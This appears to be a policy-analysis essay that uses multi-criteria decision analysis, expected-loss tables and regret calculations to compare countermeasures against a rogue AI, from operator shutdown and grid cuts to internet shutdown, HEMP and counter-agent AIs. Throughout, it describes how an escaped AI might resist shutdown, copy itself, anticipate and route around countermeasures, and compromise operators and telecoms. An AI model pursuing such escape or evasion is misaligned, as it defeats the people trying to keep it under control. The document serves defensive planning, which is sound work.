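A drastic countermeasure that does well on one criterion usually does badly on another. Routine identity checks, by contrast, can slow an AI without doing much harm or alerting it. A common way to compare options with such trade-offs is multi-criteria decision analysis, in which analysts rate every option on every criterion and then combine the ratings. The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* describes the method as an aid to decision-makers and warns against treating it as a complete solution.

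### Why adding up scores misleads

The simplest way to combine the ratings is a weighted sum,

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + k₆u₆,

where each u is a measure's score on one criterion and each k is the weight of that criterion. Methods of this kind are compensatory. As *A totally non-compensatory multi-criteria method for evaluating and improving level of satisfaction* (2025) explains, a high score on one criterion should make up for a low score on another. That is reasonable for someone choosing a flat, because a big kitchen can make up for a long commute.

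Averaging scores across the criteria gives absurd results for countermeasures. Suppose that six equally weighted criteria are scored from 0 to 10, and one option is a public appeal asking the AI to stop. The appeal scores 0 for eliminating copies, but it scores 10 on the other five criteria because it is immediate, needs no preparation, works no worse against an AI that expects it, harms nobody and leaves nothing to undo. Its average is 8.3, which is higher than the 7.2 for an operator shutdown that scores 6 for eliminating copies and 8, 7, 5, 8 and 9 on the other criteria.

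Analysts could fix this example by giving the first criterion more than about 30 percent of the weight. But if they gave it half, a measure that was certain to destroy the AI could score 7.5, above the operator shutdown's 6.7, even if it killed more people than the AI would.

The mistake is to add things that should be multiplied. Speed has no value in a measure that does not work. To prevent a catastrophe, people must be able to carry out the measure, it must take effect in time, the AI must not have prepared a way around it, and whatever remains of the AI must be unable to cause the catastrophe. Effectiveness is therefore

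e = e₁ × e₂ × e₃ × e₄,

where each factor is the probability that one of these conditions holds, given that the earlier ones do. Eliminating every copy is one way to meet the last condition, and containing the AI until people can neutralise it is another.

| | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ | e₄ | Average | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 95% | 95% | 95% | 5% | 73% | 4% |
| Measure B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 24% |

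Measure A has the better average, but measure B is more than five times as likely to work.

Four of the six criteria therefore matter mainly through effectiveness. The other two, collateral harm and reversibility, largely determine C, because a measure does more harm the longer it takes to undo. The break-even rule compares effectiveness directly with C. Reversibility also has some value of its own, since it lets officials change their minds. Governments pay for preparation before a crisis, so that cost should not affect their choice during one.

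### Minimum requirements and matters of degree

British guidance on spending decisions avoids some of these problems with a two-stage process. According to *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, analysts first rate the options red, amber or green against a list of critical success factors, and dismiss any rated red. They must then compare the shortlisted options by cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis, without using scores.

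The same approach would suit countermeasures, with four minimum requirements:

- Somebody has the equipment and authority to carry out the measure.
- It can take effect before the AI does irreparable harm.
- It is effective enough that its benefit could exceed its collateral harm if the threat were certain.
- People can still respond if it fails.

The other criteria are matters of degree. Restoring power in three days is better than restoring it in five, but neither duration is enough by itself to make a blackout acceptable or unacceptable.

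Strict cut-offs can also exclude too much. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) describes a buyer who has three cars rated "good", notices that one has an acceleration time of 29.6 seconds, and sets a limit of 29.5. The buyer loses little, because two other cars remain. Officials fighting a rogue AI might have no other measure left if a cut-off rules one out. They should be strict about physical limits, but more flexible about a missing legal power if a legislature or court could supply it in time.

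Analysts can also discard a measure that is worse than another on some criteria and better on none. If a data centre's operator is willing and able to switch off its machines, cutting the site's grid power is such a measure. It leaves the same stored copies of the AI, takes longer because backup generators keep the machines running, needs more preparation, gives the AI more warning, does more harm and is harder to undo. It is worth considering only because the operator might refuse or be unable to act.

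HEMP is worse than the other measures in almost every way, but it could destroy hardware that nobody has located and that is not connected to any network.

### The main conflicts

Speed conflicts with certainty about the threat, because evidence takes time to collect. But officials need much less certainty for a mild measure. Suppose the threat would cause a loss of 1,000 and two measures would each prevent it half the time. A measure that causes a loss of 1 is worth using if the threat is more than 0.2 percent likely, while one that causes a loss of 200 needs a probability above 40 percent. Officials could start the first almost immediately and keep investigating, but they could not rely on monitoring alone to establish quickly whether the threat is real. According to Axios, the AI research non-profit METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously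 unknown vulnerabilities.

Reach conflicts with collateral harm when officials do not know which machines the AI is using, because they must disable many that it is not using. Gruetzemacher thinks such indiscriminate disruption may well be necessary. He also thinks an AI that has spread beyond one data centre is probably in a great many places, so closing two or three sites is unlikely to be enough.

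Preparation conflicts with secrecy, because partners and rivals need to know about the plan, but telling them could also reveal it to the AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends clearly communicated escalation ladders and openness about data centres to keep deterrence stable between states that threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. Similar openness would be most valuable for a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), since a surprised nuclear power might retaliate. A company that wants to stop its own model has much less to gain from publishing details of its plan.

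Reversibility conflicts with lasting effect, because an AI might be able to restart anything that people can restart. Salesforce's software firm MuleSoft makes an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, an agent or a whole company account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. People can use such a switch on fairly weak evidence because a mistake is easy to correct. However, it would not stop an AI that had obtained credentials elsewhere. Destroying the hardware would have a more lasting effect, but a mistake would be harder to correct.

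Loosening the limits on a counter-agent makes it more likely to beat a rogue AI but harder for people to control. Gruetzemacher expects a hunter/killer AI would need to be about as unconstrained as the AI it was hunting. Suppose strict limits give the counter-agent a 10 percent chance of winning and a 95 percent chance of staying under control, moderate limits give 40 and 75 percent, and loose limits give 70 and 30 percent. If winning and staying under control are independent, the chance of both is 9.5 percent with strict limits, 30 percent with moderate ones and 21 percent with loose ones. Moderate limits are the best of the three, but the counter-agent would still lose, escape control or both 70 percent of the time.

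### Five measures on six criteria

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence for each measure. They assume the preparations that existed in late 2026 and an AI with some copies outside its developer's control. "Grid power cut" means disconnecting one data centre or a cluster of them. A good rating for foreseeability would mean that knowing about the measure in advance helps the AI very little.

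| | Operator shutdown | Grid power cut | Internet shutdown | HEMP | Counter-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminating every copy | Poor: misses copies on other people's machines | Poor: stored copies survive | Poor: copies stay on their machines | Poor: shielded and distant machines survive | Fair: they search for copies but cannot reach disconnected machines |
| Speed | Good: minutes if the operator agrees | Poor: legal delays and backup power | Poor: too many sites and companies | Fair: one burst acts at once, but a worldwide campaign could take days | Fair: software spreads quickly but starts behind the AI |
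| Pre-positioning | Fair: controls exist, but the power to compel their use is weak | Poor: no clear legal power or procedure | Poor: foreign operators have agreed to nothing | Poor: weapons exist, but understandings with nuclear powers do not | Poor: the technology is still hypothetical |
| Foreseeability | Fair: the AI could leave early, but a manual switch is hard to block | Poor: the AI could move while generators run | Poor: the AI could arrange other routes | Fair: the AI could use shielded sites, but shielding takes time to build | Poor: the AI could secure its machines or misuse a stop command |
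| Collateral harm | Good: users lose one service or site | Fair: small for one site, but larger for a cluster | Poor: supply chains, finance and public safety suffer | Poor: long blackouts and a risk of nuclear war | Fair: limited if they stay under control |
| Reversibility | Good: the machines are intact | Fair: hours or days if equipment survives | Fair: days if nobody has damaged equipment | Poor: replacing transformers can take years | Poor: owners may have to clean every machine |

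If analysts counted a good rating as 2, a fair one as 1 and a poor one as 0, the operator shutdown would get 8 points, counter-agents 3, the grid power cut and HEMP 2 each, and the internet shutdown 1. A nuclear attack would then score the same as disconnecting a data centre and higher than an internet shutdown. One reason is that "poor" covers both an interrupted supply chain and a nuclear war. A finer scale would help with that, but adding the scores would still be a mistake.

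The counter-agent ratings are the least reliable because no working example exists. The ratings for the operator shutdown are more reliable, but they depend heavily on how far the AI has spread.

### Severity classes and types of incident

Gruetzemacher does take the type of incident into account. He first divides measures into three classes by how much they restrict critical infrastructure:

- Class 0 measures disrupt a single data centre at most.
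- Class 1 measures significantly restrict infrastructure, for example by shutting down groups of data centres, disconnecting networks or disabling robots.
- Class 2 measures are widespread emergency shutdowns of critical infrastructure, including power and factories. He suggests that HEMP could produce the same conditions.

He intends the classes to differ in severity by roughly a factor of ten, and he admits that the boundaries are unclear. For example, he puts counter-agents in Class 0 in one place and Class 1 in another. Both could be right, since a counter-agent is a local measure if it stays on the developer's own machines but not if it enters computers around the world.

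A higher class means more disruption, but not necessarily a better chance of success. If a Class 1 measure failed, officials would need some reason to think that a harsher Class 2 measure would avoid the same failure. A wider blackout, for example, would not help much if the first had failed because the AI had its own generators.

To match measures to incidents, Gruetzemacher sorts adversarial incidents by how capable the AI is and how deeply it has become embedded in the systems around it.

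| | Little entrenchment | Deep entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI | Self-exfiltration window: it has just become independent and still relies on identifiable machines | "Rogue AI", in a narrower sense than usual: it resists control, anticipates countermeasures and may own money or physical assets |
| Less capable AI | Nuisance rogue: it resists shutdown but is not seriously hard to contain | Swarm: many simple agents copy themselves across cloud services and consumer devices |

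For accidental incidents, he replaces capability with how fast events unfold and how tightly the systems are connected. In a "cascade event", failures spread between AI systems too quickly for people to supervise, as in a sudden stock-market crash. In "slow capture", people lose control over several years as they become dependent on AI. A circuit-breaker could stop a cascade, but a sudden shutdown would be a terrible response to slow capture, because people would have lost the skills to cope without AI.

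### How the ranking changes

The next table ranks the measures in three of the adversarial situations. It leaves out the nuisance rogue, which ordinary measures should be able to stop. The ranks are again judgements, and they assume that the threat is real, that each measure was prepared in advance, and that officials can use only one.

| | Capable AI, just escaped, few copies | Swarm of modest agents | Capable AI embedded in infrastructure |
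|---|---|---|---|
| Operator shutdown | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Grid power cut | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Counter-agents | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Internet shutdown | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| HEMP | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When a capable AI has just escaped, officials can still hope to find all its copies. An operator shutdown is quick, precise and fairly likely to work, and a grid power cut is the next best choice if the operator won't cooperate. Counter-agents would face a strong opponent for little benefit, since there are few machines to search. An internet shutdown might keep the AI where it is but would probably take too long. Gruetzemacher thinks that, without significant regulation, only developers are likely to be able to stop an adversarial incident at this stage.

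Against a swarm, counter-agents move from third place to first because they can search for copies that nobody has located. Each agent in the swarm is also unsophisticated, so a counter-agent might beat it even with strict limits on its own behaviour. Operator shutdown comes second, since cloud companies could still remove the agents on their own machines. Cutting the power drops to fourth because reaching agents on household devices would mean blacking out whole cities.

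The ranking of operator shutdown and counter-agents reverses because of the first criterion, the chance of eliminating every copy. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* supports this part of the ranking. It rates the technology for monitoring or restricting data centres as highly ready, but gives the equivalent technology for consumer computers a low readiness rating.

Whether cutting grid power or shutting down the internet does more collateral harm depends on how widely the AI has spread. Disconnecting one known building from the grid does far less harm than shutting down the internet, but a blackout wide enough to reach a scattered AI would probably do more.

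Foreseeability matters most against a capable AI embedded in infrastructure. Such an AI has had time to put copies beyond the reach of any one operator and perhaps to compromise some of the operators. It may also be running services that hospitals or banks need, which makes a shutdown more harmful. The internet shutdown now ranks above the operator shutdown because it could at least make it harder for undiscovered copies to coordinate. A capable AI might well defeat counter-agents, and they rank first only because the alternatives are so weak.

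HEMP ranks last in each comparison because of its collateral harm and doubtful effectiveness. The strongest case for using it is probably against an embedded AI that controls large numbers of robots, once every other measure has failed.

The comparison also depends heavily on the assumption about preparation. In a crisis today, counter-agents would fail the first minimum requirement, and so would an internet shutdown without the cooperation of foreign network operators. That would leave the operator shutdown as the best available measure in all three situations, although it would probably not be enough against a swarm or an embedded AI.

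### Combining measures

Officials would rarely have to choose only one measure. Combinations work best when the measures fail for different reasons. Suppose officials have a 60 percent chance of finding where the AI is running. If they find it, an operator shutdown and a grid power cut each have an independent 70 percent chance of working. Either measure alone then has a 42 percent chance of success. Using both raises this only to about 55 percent, because neither helps if officials cannot find the AI.

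Now suppose they combine the operator shutdown with a counter-agent that works only 30 percent of the time but can work even when the AI's location is unknown. If the two fail independently, the combination is 59 percent effective. The weaker measure adds more because it does not fail for the same reason as the shutdown.

The order of the measures also matters, and Vermeer and Gruetzemacher disagree about it. Vermeer would release counter-agents before shutting down the internet, with HEMP as a last resort, whereas Gruetzemacher would contain the AI first.

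A rogue AI can keep spreading while counter-agents search for it, but shutting down the internet first would prevent the counter-agents from reaching most of the machines they need to search.

A simple model shows when each order is better. Suppose the AI has 100 copies, which double every six hours until officials cut the internet. Counter-agents remove 97 percent of the copies they can reach. If officials cut the internet immediately, the counter-agents can reach only 30 percent of the copies, so about 71 survive. If officials wait t hours for the counter-agents to finish, the number of survivors is

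0.03 × 100 × 2^(t/6).

If the counter-agents take 12 hours, Vermeer's order leaves 12 surviving copies, far fewer than the 71 under Gruetzemacher's. If they take 48 hours, Vermeer's leaves 768. The two orders leave the same number at about 27 hours, so Vermeer's is better if the counter-agents are faster than that, and Gruetzemacher's if they are slower.

The model is somewhat biased against Gruetzemacher's order, because 71 isolated copies may be less dangerous than a smaller number that can communicate until the shutdown begins. Nobody knows how quickly a counter-agent could work, so containing the AI first seems the safer default if officials have a practical way to do it.

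An internet shutdown would also cut off the people coordinating the response. In all four of the RAND exercises that Smith and colleagues describe, participants recommended actions that needed large-scale coordination with companies, other countries and civil society. Participants in one exercise said that the AI would probably already have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, and they wanted a separate, trusted system. If they are right, responders would lose less from a shutdown than it first appears, because they could not safely use the internet anyway. But they would need that separate system in place before the shutdown.

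Dividing the network into sections might be a reasonable compromise. Authorities could cut the links between sections while leaving each one working internally, then send counter-agents through one section at a time. This would slow the AI's spread while letting the counter-agents keep searching for it. Each section would need its own counter-agents, computing power and staff, so authorities would have to plan the divisions beforehand. A clever AI might also find links between sections that nobody had cut.

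A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) should be used last, partly because it could destroy equipment that the other measures need. An operator shutdown leaves all the other measures available. When two measures seem about equally good, officials should generally start with the one that interferes less with using the other.

Some participants in two of the RAND exercises thought that civilians might have to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others objected that this could destroy systems people needed to end the crisis.

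### Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

All these comparisons depend on probabilities that officials will not know. RAND's participants were also unsure about the wider social and economic effects of the emergency actions they wanted to take. But officials can sometimes make a good choice without precise estimates.

They can begin with ranges. Suppose a capable AI has just escaped and will cause a loss of 1,000 if nobody stops it. The expected loss from using a measure is C + 1,000(1 − e). The ranges in this table are invented for illustration.

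| | Effectiveness | Collateral harm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator shutdown | 40–80 percent | 10 | 210–610 |
| Counter-agents | 5–60 percent | 20–500 | 420–1,450 |
| HEMP | 0–30 percent | 200–1,000 | 900–2,000 |

Even the most favorable estimate for HEMP is worse here than the least favorable estimate for the operator shutdown, so officials can reject HEMP without more precise numbers. The ranges for the operator shutdown and counter-agents overlap, so better estimates could change the choice between those two.

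Officials may also be unsure which situation they are in. One approach is to pick the choice whose largest regret across the situations is smallest. A choice's regret in a given situation is its expected loss minus that of the best available choice. The next table gives invented expected losses that match the earlier rankings. It omits grid power cuts because their harm depends so much on how wide an area they cover.

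| | Few copies | Swarm | Embedded AI | False alarm | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 690 |
| Operator shutdown | 310 | 810 | 980 | 10 | 260 |
| Internet shutdown | 900 | 850 | 950 | 150 | 590 |
| Counter-agents | 850 | 550 | 900 | 50 | 540 |
| HEMP | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 400 | 990 |

For example, if officials choose counter-agents and the AI has only a few copies, their regret is 850 − 310 = 540. The operator shutdown has the lowest worst-case regret, at 260. It works very well if the AI has just escaped, does little harm in a false alarm, and is not much worse than the alternatives against an embedded AI.

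Officials who wanted to minimise the worst possible loss would instead choose counter-agents, for which the worst loss is 900, compared with 980 for an operator shutdown. Minimising regret seems more sensible here, because officials who looked only at the worst loss would base the decision entirely on the embedded AI, against which nothing works well, and ignore a chance to stop the AI easily if it had only just escaped.

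Regret depends on which options are in the table, so adding or removing one can change the choice between the others. Removing counter-agents would not change the choice here, because the operator shutdown would still have the smallest worst-case regret. The method also ignores how likely each situation is. If officials were almost certain that they faced a swarm, they should use counter-agents, however much they might regret it in a less likely case.

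The most useful test is often how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the choice. The table assumes that counter-agents are 50 percent effective against a swarm. They would remain the best choice until their effectiveness fell below 24 percent, so that ranking could stay the same despite a large error. The table assumes that they are 15 percent effective against an embedded AI, and the internet shutdown would be better if their effectiveness were below 10 percent. Nobody can currently estimate a counter-agent's effectiveness to within five percentage points, so officials should put little trust in that second ranking.

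The same test can show what officials should investigate first. Suppose they know that the threat is real and that the AI either has just escaped or has become a swarm. If q is the probability that it has just escaped, the operator shutdown has the lower expected loss when

310q + 810(1 − q) < 850q + 550(1 − q),

which means that q is greater than about 0.33. Officials do not need to know q exactly. They only need to decide whether there is at least a one in three chance that the AI is still in a few places, and evidence about where it is running would help them more than a slightly better estimate of how well either measure works.
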